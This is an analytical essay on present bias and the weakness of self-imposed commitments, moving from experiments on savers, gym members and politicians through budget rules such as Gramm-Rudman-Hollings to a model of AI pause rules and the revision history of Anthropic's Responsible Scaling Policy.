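The results have limits, though. The researchers provided the $80, and people may think harder when they could lose their own money. In the studies that Carrera and colleagues list, average take-up of penalty contracts was 47% when researchers provided the stake, more than double the rate when people risked their own money. Experience may also matter, since among the data-entry workers studied by Kaur and co-authors, take-up became a sign of present bias only after workers had encountered the contracts repeatedly.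 And just over half of the members who accepted a contract for more visits turned down the matching contract for fewer, so some of them may really have wanted to bind themselves. But even in that group, Carrera and colleagues found no link between accepting and how much members valued being pushed.

It is still uncertain whether people mistakenly accept other kinds of commitment as often. In *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, Suchy and Toussaert (2024) plan to examine this on a food-ordering platform by asking people about the same meals twice and in three different ways, to see how consistent their preferences are.

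### Doubts about whether the commitment will work

A person can know that she needs help and still turn down a commitment because she expects it to fail. Westphal registered an experiment on this with 249 students in *Demand for Commitment in Volunteering* (2021) and published the results in 2024. Students chose between various unconditional sums and $25 that they would receive only if they volunteered for a non-profit organisation in the next month. The unconditional sum at which a student switched showed how much she valued the commitment. About half the students first learned whether their survey answers suggested that they were present-biased and would struggle to get round to volunteering.

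The information corrected students' beliefs about their present bias but didn't increase their demand for commitment. Westphal attributes this to their accurate belief that they might not volunteer even with $25 at stake. For example, a student who thinks she has a 60% chance of volunteering if offered the $25 expects to collect $15. She should prefer the conditional $25 to an unconditional $20 only if the added motivation to volunteer is worth more than $5 to her.

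John's partially naive saver signs a weak contract because she thinks it is strong enough. Westphal's students, by contrast, saw that the contract might be too weak and were reluctant to pay for it, so their low demand came at least partly from self-knowledge. Westphal offered only one amount, so the experiment doesn't show whether the students would have wanted a stronger commitment.

Some people do seem to prefer stronger commitments. In *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?* (Beshears, Laibson and co-authors, 2020), participants divided money from the researchers between accounts. Carrera and colleagues report that participants put 39% to 46% of the money into accounts with a penalty for early withdrawal, but 56% into an account that ruled out early withdrawal.

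Someone who expected no temptation would have had no reason to prefer the strictest account, because it could only get in her way. Random mistakes could explain some of the deposits, but they don't explain why people put more into the stricter account. The pattern fits savers who doubted that a penalty would stop them from withdrawing early. It also counts against the idea that people who bind themselves usually look for the weakest restraint they think will work. But when all the options cost nothing to set up, a saver has little reason to choose a less strict one. She also risks less by locking up money she has just received than money she was counting on for rent.

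Other studies give the idea some support. When people had their own money at stake, average take-up was 42% for commitments that removed an option and 22% for those that imposed a penalty. These averages come from separate studies of different activities, so strictness may not be the reason for the gap. Another reason may be that savers eventually get their money back from a locked account but can lose it permanently to a penalty.

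### When naivete lowers demand, and when it raises it

Naivete lowers demand for commitment when the commitment would work and would seldom punish a good decision. When the cost of Laibson's chore varies only between $10 and $30, doing it on the first day is never very expensive, and a sophisticated person gains by binding herself. A partially naive person declines only because she thinks she will do the chore without being bound.

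Naivete tends to raise demand for a commitment that often fails. Someone who overestimates her self-control also overestimates her chance of meeting the target, so she expects to lose less to the penalty than she probably will. This fits the gym members, who became less willing to sign once they had more realistic expectations. It also fits John's savers, since only the partially naive sign among those with a severe bias.

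Whether take-up is "too low" should therefore be judged against what the same people would choose from the same offers if their β̂ equalled their β. The number of people with present bias is a poor standard, because many of them would decline even if they knew themselves perfectly. Judged against her own choice with an accurate β̂, the person who declines to commit to the $10–$30 chore demands too little commitment. When the cost can be anything from $0 to $40, the partially naive person who declines makes the right choice, despite her mistaken view of herself. At the gym, Carrera and colleagues conclude that take-up was too high, since the contracts should have been unattractive to many people who fully understood their bias.

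*Pessimism and Overcommitment* (Ek and Samahita, 2019) compares what people would pay for a commitment with what they lose without it. In the experiment, 289 students in the Czech Republic spent half an hour watching numbers change on a screen, and earned money by reporting the latest number when a prompt appeared. A second half-hour would add a button that let them surf the internet but ended their earnings. Before it began, they stated how much they would pay to have the button removed. Ek and Samahita left the button in place for many who had offered to pay, to measure how much those students lost to temptation.

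Ek and Samahita found that 23% of students offered more to avoid the temptation than it cost them in earnings, while fewer than 5% offered too little. Some people might reasonably pay to avoid the strain of resisting, but 17% still offered too much after Ek and Samahita allowed for that. The main reason seems to be that students underestimated how well they would work with the button there. However, the button may not have been very tempting, and students couldn't offer less than nothing, so random errors would have pushed their offers up more than down. The experiment shows that people can want too much commitment, but not how common this is when temptation is strong.

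People who turn down the commitments on offer may also want better ones. A student who refuses to stake $25 might accept a stronger arrangement that excused her if she fell ill, but someone would have to design it and check her excuses. In his 2018 lecture, Laibson argues that employers and schools already help many people control themselves by imposing deadlines and supervision, but don't advertise these as aids to self-control. People may join because earlier members did well, without knowing why. He calls the combination of widespread restraints and little open demand for them the commitment puzzle. Naivete is part of his explanation, since a firm has little reason to advertise a restraint to people who think they don't need one.

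A government's refusal to adopt an AI pause rule would therefore be weak evidence of naivete on its own. Its officials might expect circumstances that no trigger could describe in advance, or doubt that the rule would hold. Their forecasts of what they would do without the rule would be better evidence, especially if recorded before the trigger was met.

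## Do governments and officials misjudge their own future delay?

No study seems to have asked politicians to predict their own later choices and then checked the predictions, so there is no estimate of β̂ for ministers or legislators. Researchers have measured how patient officials are, and governments have published many budget forecasts that turned out too optimistic. The forecasts are better evidence of misjudgement than the patience measurements, but it is hard to tell whether the governments believed them.

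### How patient are politicians?

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same decision tasks as ordinary citizens. In one task, politicians could build a community centre in six months with a guaranteed $10 million, or wait two years for a larger sum, which rose in steps from $11 million to $25 million. The sum at which a politician first chose to wait shows how patient she is.

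The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* give results for 211 politicians and 1,538 citizens, excluding people who answered inconsistently. On average, the politicians switched at $14.31 million and the citizens at $14.63 million, a difference that could be due to chance. Canadian politicians seemed slightly more patient than Canadian citizens, and Israeli politicians slightly less patient than Israeli citizens, though only 29 Israeli politicians were included. Politicians who read a version that mentioned an election switched at an amount about $0.6 million higher than those who did not, but that could also be due to chance.

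This task can't detect present bias in the β-δ model, because both options have only future benefits. The model multiplies both benefits by β, so β cancels out, and a politician with β = 0.6 would give the same answers as one with β = 1 and the same δ. The task also doesn't measure β̂, because politicians didn't have to predict their later choices.

Another of their tasks is closer to misjudgement. It described a government loan programme that had fallen short of its projected return, and officials projected that another $100 million and one more year would recover the whole shortfall. 84% of politicians voted to continue, compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as spending more because money had already been lost. But the politicians voted to continue about as often when the shortfall was $50 million as when it was $200 million, so they may simply have believed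 the new projection. Expecting next year to go to plan when this year didn't is a mistake similar to naivete, although it concerns the programme's performance and not the politician's own conduct.

Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014), in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, studied how patience relates to support for treaties. Their participants were 92 members of the American policy elite, including former members of Congress, senior officials and business strategists, and 509 university students. Each person made twenty choices between a $100 prize paid within thirty days and a larger prize paid within sixty. More patient participants preferred to negotiate a trade agreement with more countries, which promised larger long-run benefits but harder bargaining first. The student sample was large enough to show this with some confidence, and the elite sample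 showed similar patterns. Here too both prizes were delayed, so the measure gives little information about β and none about β̂.

People in that study were also more willing to ratify a treaty if it had a mechanism to punish countries that broke it. They may have wanted to bind their own country, but they may also have wanted to bind the others, since the survey described a treaty that was worth more to each member the more the others complied. Even a negotiator who expected their own country to comply without the threat of punishment would have good reason to want the mechanism.

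Skill at anticipating other people mattered twice as much as enforcement to whether participants favoured ratifying. Hafner-Burton and colleagues measured this skill with a game in which players win by guessing what others will guess, and those who thought further ahead in the game were more likely to favour ratifying. *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law* gives strategic reasoning as an example of how elites differ from other people, and warns that such differences make it hard to generalise to elites from more accessible subjects. Ministers may therefore foresee more or less of their own bias than students and gym members do.

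Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) posed a more realistic policy dilemma in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*. Over three years, they asked more than 1,500 Canadian local politicians whether to repair or replace a bridge in very poor condition. Emergency repairs would take a few months and last ten years. A new bridge would last at least sixty years, but building it would take five years and disrupt traffic throughout. Politicians who thought voters look to the long term were much more willing to choose the new bridge. The closeness of the next election made no detectable difference.

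After the first year, the researchers rewrote the question to make the disruption worse and more vivid, and 629 politicians answered both versions. The change affected choices mostly among politicians who thought voters were short-sighted. This is close to an experiment on how politicians respond to a plan when its costs seem larger, but the second version described a worse disruption, so it was reasonable to answer differently, and nobody had asked the politicians beforehand how they would react. If the result carries over to AI, someone designing a pause would have to predict what later officeholders will believe about voters, as well as how much they will dislike the costs.

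### How consistent people form an inconsistent group

A government can reverse its plans even if nobody in it has present bias. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives an example with two people who share everything and choose the option with the larger total benefit. Both discount the future at a constant rate, so each is consistent over time, but one values tomorrow's benefits at 50% of today's and the other at 80%. They can each have 10 units today or 15 tomorrow.

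If they choose today, taking the 10 units is worth 10 + 10 = 20 to them jointly, and waiting is worth 15 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.8 = 19.5, so they take the 10. If they plan the same choice a day ahead, taking the 10 is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13, and waiting is worth 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they plan to wait. When the day comes, they face the first choice again and take the 10.

The reversal happens because the impatient person cares less about a date the further away it is, so the patient person dominates plans for the far future. Ten days ahead, the impatient person's stake is less than 1% of the patient person's. As the date approaches, that stake grows until it changes the decision.

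Jackson and Yariv prove more generally that if members differ in patience, any collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't just follow one member must be inconsistent over time. If the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' welfare, as in the example, the inconsistency takes the form of present bias. Voting can instead produce cycles in which the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the laboratory experiments in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), people chose on behalf of others who differed in how heavily they discounted the future. Three-quarters of the choosers showed present bias and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

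The reversal can happen without any misjudgement. The two people in the example could do the arithmetic in advance and see it coming. Neither of them changes their mind, since the impatient one wanted the 10 units all along and the patient one always wanted to wait. A coalition could likewise adopt an AI pause and later lift it, even if every member correctly predicted that outcome. The impatient members would also have resisted a strong rule from the start, so a weak pause might be a concession to win their agreement rather than a sign that anyone was naive.

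Real groups can also contain members who have present bias. Chaudhry and Hussain (2024), in *Fickle groups*, asked 425 community health workers in Pakistan to divide household visits between two dates a week apart, sometimes alone and sometimes in randomly formed pairs. They chose a week before the first date and again on that date. In the second choice, individuals assigned about 9% fewer visits to the earlier date than they had in advance, and pairs assigned 13% fewer. A pair's bias depended mostly on its more present-biased member. Unlike the studies of politicians, this experiment used work that had to start at once, so it could detect present bias. But the participants were frontline workers, not policymakers, and the researchers compared plans with later choices, without any predictions of those choices.

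### Governments' forecasts of their own budgets

A budget forecast resembles β̂ more closely than a patience score does, because a government that forecasts its deficit is partly predicting its own decisions on tax and spending. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compares official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, the forecasts were too optimistic about both economic growth and the budget balance. The bias was larger during booms, and larger in three-year forecasts than in shorter ones. Frankel argues that this helps to explain excessive deficits, since a government that expects a boom to last sees no need to cut back. According to an NBER summary of the work, *Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts* (2011), he thinks this complacency contributed to tax cuts and spending increases.

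Naivete would produce this pattern over time, because a government that always plans to start saving next year, and never does, will be further from its forecast after three years than after one. But errors about growth also build up over time, and a finance ministry that overestimates growth has misjudged the economy rather than its own behavior. Measuring anything like β̂ would require separating the part of each error that came from the economy from the part that came from the government's failure to make the cuts it had announced.

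It is even harder to establish whether these governments expected to comply with their own plans. Euro area members had agreed to a deficit limit of 3% of national income under the Stability and Growth Pact. Frankel and Schreger, in *Overoptimistic Official Forecasts in the Eurozone and Fiscal Rules*, find that members put off painful adjustment by forecasting that growth and budgets would improve. In a later paper, Frankel and Schreger report that between 1999 and 2007 euro area governments carefully, and wrongly, avoided forecasting deficits above the limit, while private forecasters did not.

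The governments could have been bluffing or sincerely naive. A government might bluff because a forecast just inside the limit postpones an argument with the other members, and the private figures suggest that a more realistic forecast was available. But a naive finance minister would publish much the same number, because she plans to get the deficit under 3%, trusts herself to do it, and reports the plan as her forecast. Private forecasters have no such plan to believe in, which could explain why their forecasts were more realistic. Only confidential forecasts from inside the ministries could separate the two explanations. The difference is important because a government that is bluffing isn't misjudging its own future behavior.

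### Gramm-Rudman-Hollings

The United States tried to bind itself more tightly with the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings. The Act set a limit on the federal deficit that fell each year until it reached zero in fiscal year 1991. If the projected deficit was too far above the limit, automatic cuts would fall on defence and domestic programmes, although Social Security and some other large programmes were exempt. Congress relaxed the limits in 1987 and abandoned this approach in 1990.

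| Fiscal year | Limit set in 1985 | Limit set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |
| 1992 | – | 28 | 290 |
| 1993 | – | 0 | 255 |

In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the law's procedure for ordering the automatic cuts because it gave executive power to an official whom Congress could remove. Congress had to revise the law to repair that procedure if it wanted the cuts to work, but it didn't have to raise the limits. It raised them anyway, setting the 1988 limit at the level originally set for 1987.

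The new schedule lowered the deficit target by only $8 billion between 1988 and 1989, then by $36 billion in each of the next three years. A balanced budget was about six years away, as it had been in 1985. This schedule is consistent with partial naivete, since a partially naive planner would make small cuts now and trust her future self to make the large ones. It is also consistent with a politician wanting to get past the November 1988 election, since the larger reductions began in fiscal year 1990, which didn't start until October 1989.

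By 1990 the economy was weakening and the government was paying to rescue failed savings institutions. The automatic cuts due that autumn were larger than either party would accept. Congress and President Bush replaced the fixed deficit limits with caps on annual spending and a rule that new tax cuts or benefit increases had to be paid for. These rules applied to decisions Congress made, whereas the deficit also depended on the economy.

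Senator Rudman, a sponsor of the 1985 law, called it "a bad idea whose time has come", which suggests he was not optimistic about his colleagues. Supporters hoped the automatic cuts would be so unpleasant that Congress and the president would agree on better ones. If so, they knew they would be reluctant, chose a penalty to overcome that reluctance, and overestimated its effect, much as John's partially naive saver does. However, every member knew that another law could change the limits, and some may have voted for the bill to get credit for it while expecting to amend it later. Nobody seems to have recorded what members privately predicted in 1985, so the episode is consistent with partial naivete but doesn't establish it.

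Policymakers had an easier way to escape the cuts than repealing the law. The cuts depended on the projected deficit, not the actual one, so an optimistic projection could avoid them, and there was no penalty if the deficit grew later in the year. After 1987, the White House budget office made the decisive projection. Still, the deficit fell between 1986 and 1989, and the law may have contributed even though it was too weak to reach its targets.

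### Do institutions foresee more than individuals?

There is good evidence that governments put off costly adjustments and publish forecasts in which they make them on time. The claims that governments believe these forecasts and therefore write rules that are too weak rest largely on an analogy with savers and gym members. The strength of that analogy depends on whether institutions correct their members' mistakes or add to them.

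An institution has some advantages over an individual in predicting its own delay. A minister has staff who remember the last time a government made the same promise, and files that record what happened. Her opponents will readily give reasons to doubt that she will keep her word. She may also predict her successors' delay better than her own, since Fedyk found that people see delay in others more readily than in themselves.

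Chile shows that these advantages can help. It had independent expert panels estimate the long-run trends that determine how much of a deficit counts as structural. Frankel credits this with keeping official forecasts from being too optimistic, even in booms. Chile ran surpluses during the expansion of 2002 to 2007 and could afford to loosen fiscal policy in the recession that followed. But the government had to hand the estimates to people with less reason to be optimistic, so the example doesn't show that governments can foresee their own delay unaided. A government willing to do that may also have been unusually disciplined already.

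Governments also lack some of the conditions that help individuals learn to predict their own behavior. Payday borrowers, who fail often and soon, came to predict their own borrowing fairly well, but a legislature may write a deficit rule once in a decade, and it might face the trigger for an AI pause only once. The people who made the forecast have often left office by the time it fails. Officials also have an incentive to be optimistic. A finance minister who predicts that she will keep her own rule can leave the problem for later, while one who predicts that she will break it must announce unpopular cuts at once or admit to the breach in advance.

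The American experience from 1985 to 1990 suggests that even prompt feedback may not be enough. Congress missed its first deficit limit by nearly $50 billion and soon wrote a looser schedule, which it also missed, by $11 billion in 1988 and $121 billion in 1990. The euro governments could see the private forecasts but kept publishing more optimistic ones. Frankel and Schreger suggest using private forecasts in the budget process, which would probably reduce the errors, whether they come from self-deception or strategy.

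## What would an AI pause look like if its authors underestimated their later reluctance?

A government that writes an AI pause rule has to predict its own conduct, much as a finance ministry does, and that prediction affects how hard it makes the rule to abandon. The following example uses illustrative numbers to show what happens when the prediction is too optimistic.

Suppose that pausing costs 100 on the day the trigger condition arises and prevents later losses worth 150. The official in charge that day has β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so the later losses count as only 75. If she lifts the pause, she also pays the exit cost. She therefore keeps the pause only if

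150β + exit cost ≥ 100

which makes the required exit cost 25.

The official who writes the rule a year or two earlier has the same β, and may be the same person. The cost and the benefit are both still in the future for her, so she discounts them equally. The pause is therefore worth 0.5 × (150 − 100) = 25 to her, and she wants it to hold. Like John's saver, she uses β̂ to calculate the smallest exit cost that she thinks will be enough, and sets that.

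| Author's β̂ | Share of her bias she foresees | Exit cost she sets | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All | 25 | The pause holds |
| 0.6 | 80% | 10 | She abandons the pause and pays the 10 |
| 0.7 | 60% | None | She abandons the pause and pays nothing |

In this example, an official sets an exit cost only if she foresees at least two-thirds of her bias. Gym members foresaw about a third of theirs on average. An official with the same foresight would have a β̂ of about 0.83 and would publish a promise with no exit cost. If the case for pausing were weaker, she would set an exit cost, but it would be too low. For instance, if the pause prevented losses of only 110, she would set about 8 when she needed 45.

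She may not be able to choose the exit cost so finely. Suppose she can have a company policy with an exit cost of 5 or a statute with an exit cost of 40, but nothing in between. The author with β̂ = 0.6 thinks she needs 10, so she takes the statute, and the pause holds because 75 + 40 is more than 100. If the alarm is false, she loses 40 by lifting a pause that prevented nothing. But if it is real, the statute gains her 50, so she still prefers it to having no rule unless she thinks the chance of a false alarm is above about 56%.

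This lucky result depends on the gap between the options. If someone offered her a policy with an exit cost of 15, she would choose that instead, and the pause would fail. The author with β̂ = 0.7 wouldn't even choose the statute, because she expects to pause without it.

A policymaker who knows her β exactly can still set the exit cost too low if she underestimates how much pausing will cost later. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) argues that the temptation to continue will be intense once AI can do most jobs as well as skilled people, because such systems will be so valuable and the industry will lobby to keep building them. If the cost of pausing and the losses prevented both double, the required exit cost also doubles, from 25 to 50, and even the statute fails.

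### Cheap ways out

When a rule has several exits, the easiest one determines how well it binds. If breaking a pause brings a fine of 40, but an official can get around the rule for 5, the pause's exit cost is 5. The gambler in Heidhues and Kőszegi has the same problem, because she only has to reach the nearest casino that will still admit her.

A vague trigger lets people avoid a pause before it begins. Suppose a rule halts training when a model gives "substantial" help to someone building a biological weapon. Whoever applies the rule can decide, perhaps sincerely, that the help wasn't substantial. The pause then never starts, so there is no penalty for breaking it. Dickens doubts that AI developers would assess the risk rationally when pausing would certainly reduce their profits and the danger of continuing is uncertain.

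If a developer can amend its pause rule alone, the main deterrent to weakening it is embarrassment, which is hard to predict. The embarrassment would probably be smaller if the new version also included improvements people had asked for, or if other developers were loosening their rules at the same time.

An exemption for when rivals continue training is sometimes justified. If a rival's training meant that the pause prevented losses of only 90, the pause would no longer be worth its cost of 100, even to someone with no present bias. But if the pause still prevented losses of 130, the exemption would let the official end a pause worth keeping. Some rival will probably be training something on any given day, so a loosely worded exemption could apply almost all the time.

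A pause that expires automatically ends unless the official decides to extend it. She faces the cost of an extension at once, but no exit cost if she lets the pause lapse. With β = 0.5, she extends it only if doing so would prevent losses worth at least twice what it costs. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. *Mitigating pause failures*, a page by the campaign group PauseAI, rejects that length and proposes a pause with no fixed end, to last until there is broad agreement that people know how to develop the most advanced AI safely.

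A distant start date makes a pause easier to sign and also easier to drop. In the example, a pause that starts today is worth 75 − 100 = −25 to the official, while one that starts next year is worth +25, so she refuses the first and agrees to the second. But she or her successor then has a year to postpone or repeal it. A fine for training during the pause doesn't discourage that, because the pause isn't yet in force.

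### Naivete or something else?

An author who correctly foresaw her later reluctance might still include any of these features on purpose. For example, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, another forum post, predicts that calls for AI regulation will intensify as the technology improves and may come to include calls for an indefinite pause. Someone who feared that outcome would have good reason to insist on an expiry date.

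An easy exit and its use are therefore each weak evidence of naivete. The table lists five explanations for an abandoned pause, which differ mainly in what the author expected of herself when she signed.

| Explanation | What she expected to do | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Partial naivete | Keep the pause, with some reluctance | She gives it up because of costs she already knew about |
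| Insincere promise | Abandon it | She resisted any real exit cost |
| Deliberate flexibility | Abandon it in certain circumstances | She abandons it in those circumstances and keeps it in others |
| New information | Keep it unless the facts changed | People with nothing to lose from the pause change their minds too |
| Competitive pressure | Keep it if her rivals paused | She would accept a strict rule that also bound them |

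To separate present bias from new information, we could ask the official who just lifted the pause whether she would support the same pause starting next year. If she is present-biased and the facts haven't changed, she will say yes, because next year's pause is still worth +25 to her. She will say no if she has learned that the danger is smaller and a pause would prevent losses of only 80. But a politician who never meant to pause would also say yes, so this question can't identify naivete by itself.

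Insincere and naive authors are hard to tell apart because both sign a weak rule and both abandon it, but they should react differently to a proposal for a stronger one. Suppose a colleague wants to raise the exit cost from 10 to 40. The naive author expects to incur it only after a false alarm. If she puts the chance of that at 10%, the change raises her expected cost by only 3, so she has little reason to fight it. The insincere author expects to incur the extra 30 whenever the trigger condition arises, so she should resist much harder. This test can mislead, because an honest author who expects many false alarms will also resist.

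Competitive pressure could end a pause even if everyone had perfect foresight and no present bias. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among leading developers that progress may soon require a slowdown, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the American government to support an international framework that could slow development. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. A developer in that position could refuse to pause alone and still sincerely ask for a rule that stopped everyone.

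Still, developers know they have rivals when they promise to pause. If a developer promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do and later cites them as the reason for continuing, either competition has become fiercer than anyone could reasonably have expected, or the developer underestimated how much it would mind falling behind. The second is an error in predicting its own conduct, so competitive pressure and naivete can both contribute to the same broken promise.

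John could separate bad luck from misjudgement partly by looking at when many savers defaulted. Researchers may have only one AI pause to study, so they will depend much more on knowing what policymakers expected when they designed it.

The most useful record would be a private, dated forecast made when the author signs. She would write down how likely she thinks she or her successor is to keep the pause if the trigger condition arises and, separately, what she would like to happen. Public statements are usually vaguer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), for example, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who says he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until shared safety standards exist. His statement combines a forecast with a wish, gives no date, and doesn't commit any particular company, so it would be difficult to check later.

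Even a clear statement may come from someone with a stake in the matter. The forum post *We're Not Ready* is by someone who had spent months helping to get companies to adopt responsible scaling policies, which can include a conditional pause. The writer discloses a marriage to Anthropic's president and a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Such posts are useful records of what a supporter of the policies was willing to say at the time, but a financial interest can make a sincere forecast too hopeful or give someone a reason to publish a forecast they don't believe.

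### Pause now, or agree to pause later?

Advocates of a pause disagree about when it should start, and present bias could affect which side they take. In the example, the official prefers next year's pause to today's even if waiting has no advantage. But waiting may have advantages, and much of the debate is about how large they are.

In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, Katja Grace disputes two arguments for waiting to pause AI. The first is that society has limited "pausing credit", perhaps enough for a few months, and should save it for when it matters most. The second is that the public might turn against safety measures if an early pause proved unnecessary. Grace thinks pausing once would make it much easier to pause again, because the machinery would exist and people would have seen that a pause was possible. Grace adds that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are, so waiting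 until people are confident of the danger would mean starting very late.

A commenter on Grace's page disagrees about the main obstacle, arguing that few people support a pause because few believe AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, though the commenter says this is changing rapidly. The commenter thinks the best time for a pause is more than a year away but agrees that people should start building the machinery now, including plans for verifying that everyone has stopped. That machinery would help even if nobody used it straight away. In the example, if preparation reduced the cost of pausing from 100 to 75, the pause would hold with no exit cost.

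Others who replied question whether practice helps. One notes that many people judged pandemic restrictions more harshly afterward than they had at the time, and suggests that a first pause helps a second only if people think the first one worked. Another compares AI with nuclear power and argues that a regulator whose job is to prevent harm from a technology will never have a reason to let work on it resume. If so, an early pause might be too hard to leave, which is the opposite of the problem in the example.

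Tom Davidson would choose an international pause in two years over one now. More capable AI could help solve the problems that a pause is meant to allow time for, and Davidson thinks this could plausibly make the later pause ten times as beneficial. Davidson calls the view tentative and accepts that arguing over the exact date could make any pause less likely. Another participant asked why there should be only one pause, and warned that AI might speed up mathematics and coding much more than philosophy and long-term strategy, where progress is harder to check. Davidson granted that a pause today might make a later one more likely, but thought it could also make one less likely if people saw nothing useful come of it.

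*Pause For Thought*, a summary of an earlier round of the debate, describes a "surgical" version of the later pause. The leading developers would use their lead over competitors to do safety work when the time was right, and the one furthest ahead could do this without anyone else's agreement. Some had promised to do so, though the summary describes some of these promises as more believable than others.

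Dickens argues that a later pause would be harder to carry out. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up work on more powerful AI, probably by more, since improvements in capability are easier to measure. If one person with an advanced model can do what once took a team of researchers, inspectors will find it harder to catch secret projects. The economy may also have changed so much that plans made today no longer fit.

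Public pressure could offset a low exit cost, and Dickens hopes it will prove strong. The public already dislikes AI and may demand a pause if it starts taking people's jobs. In the example, their anger would work as an exit cost, because an official who lifted a popular pause would lose votes. An author who had set an exit cost of only 10 would still get her pause if the lost support added another 15.

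A conditional pause, which starts only when tests find a dangerous capability, is a compromise between the two positions. Its proponents argue that it will attract more support than an immediate pause, partly because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing. This is a real political advantage, but it would also make the rule attractive to a present-biased author, who finds distant sacrifices easy to accept. Support at signing is therefore a poor guide to how much will remain when the tests find a dangerous capability.

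Someone who prefers to wait may be present-biased or may agree with Davidson about the benefits, and we can't tell which from the date she chooses. Repeated delays would be stronger evidence of present bias. Suppose she says in 2026 that the pause should come in two years, once AI can help with safety research. If AI can do that in 2028 and she asks for two more years without a new reason, she is probably procrastinating. Dickens notes that the two sides may end up with the same date, because AI may already have reached human level by the time governments have the support and rules they need for a pause.

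## Do the AI pause commitments made so far fit that description?

The commitments made so far partly fit that description. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that would halt work on a dangerous model. Both rules had vague triggers, made allowances for what rivals did, and let the company change the wording. Anthropic has since dropped its rule. But there is little direct evidence that the people who wrote either rule underestimated how reluctant they would be to pause, and Anthropic mostly blames competition and politics for its decision. Both companies have also paused work when no outsider could have forced them to.

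### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, made if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping people make dangerous weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined the first few in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

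In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models advance faster than the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also describe this as a commitment to pause.

Anthropic decided for itself whether a model had reached a threshold, and it could also change the policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. Escaping the commitment therefore requires a board vote and a public explanation, and may embarrass the company. Earlier versions also made the promise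 partly conditional by warning that Anthropic might drop key requirements if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

The table draws on the version history published by Anthropic (2026) and on the policy's own list of changes.

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | First policy, with an implied duty to pause |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Full tests every six months instead of three, and less specific testing rules; duty to pause kept |
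| March 2025 | 2.1 | New capability thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Fewer kinds of attacker that ASL-3 security must stop |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | No more duty to pause regardless of rivals; regular risk reports and public safety goals added |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Clearer wording that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
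| April 2026 | 3.2 | Trust may request outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic loosened some requirements around the time they began to bind. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit, then extended the limit to six months, saying that frequent deadlines led to rushed testing. In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use, it decided that ASL-3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main threat was widespread misuse of a model, which didn't depend on the few employees who might be able to steal one.

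Both arguments may be right. But someone who underestimated how hard a requirement would be to meet might also find good reasons to relax it as the deadline approached, so these changes are weak evidence either way.

Anthropic did keep the central promise the first time it applied. It wasn't sure that its models had passed the ASL-3 threshold, but it put the safeguards in place anyway. These included filters that block dangerous requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop them and that the cost was reasonable. As with the data-entry workers who set themselves modest targets, we can't infer from this what the company would have done if keeping the promise had meant stopping work.

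### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) argues that three problems had combined to make the old policy unworkable.

One was that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company that isn't sure whether its own model is dangerous will struggle to persuade rivals and governments to act.

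Politics was another problem. Anthropic had hoped that other developers would copy its policy and that governments would eventually make such policies law. This partly happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish safety frameworks. But governments had begun to put competitiveness and growth first, and Anthropic saw little progress on safety at the US federal level.

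The third problem was that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security able to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

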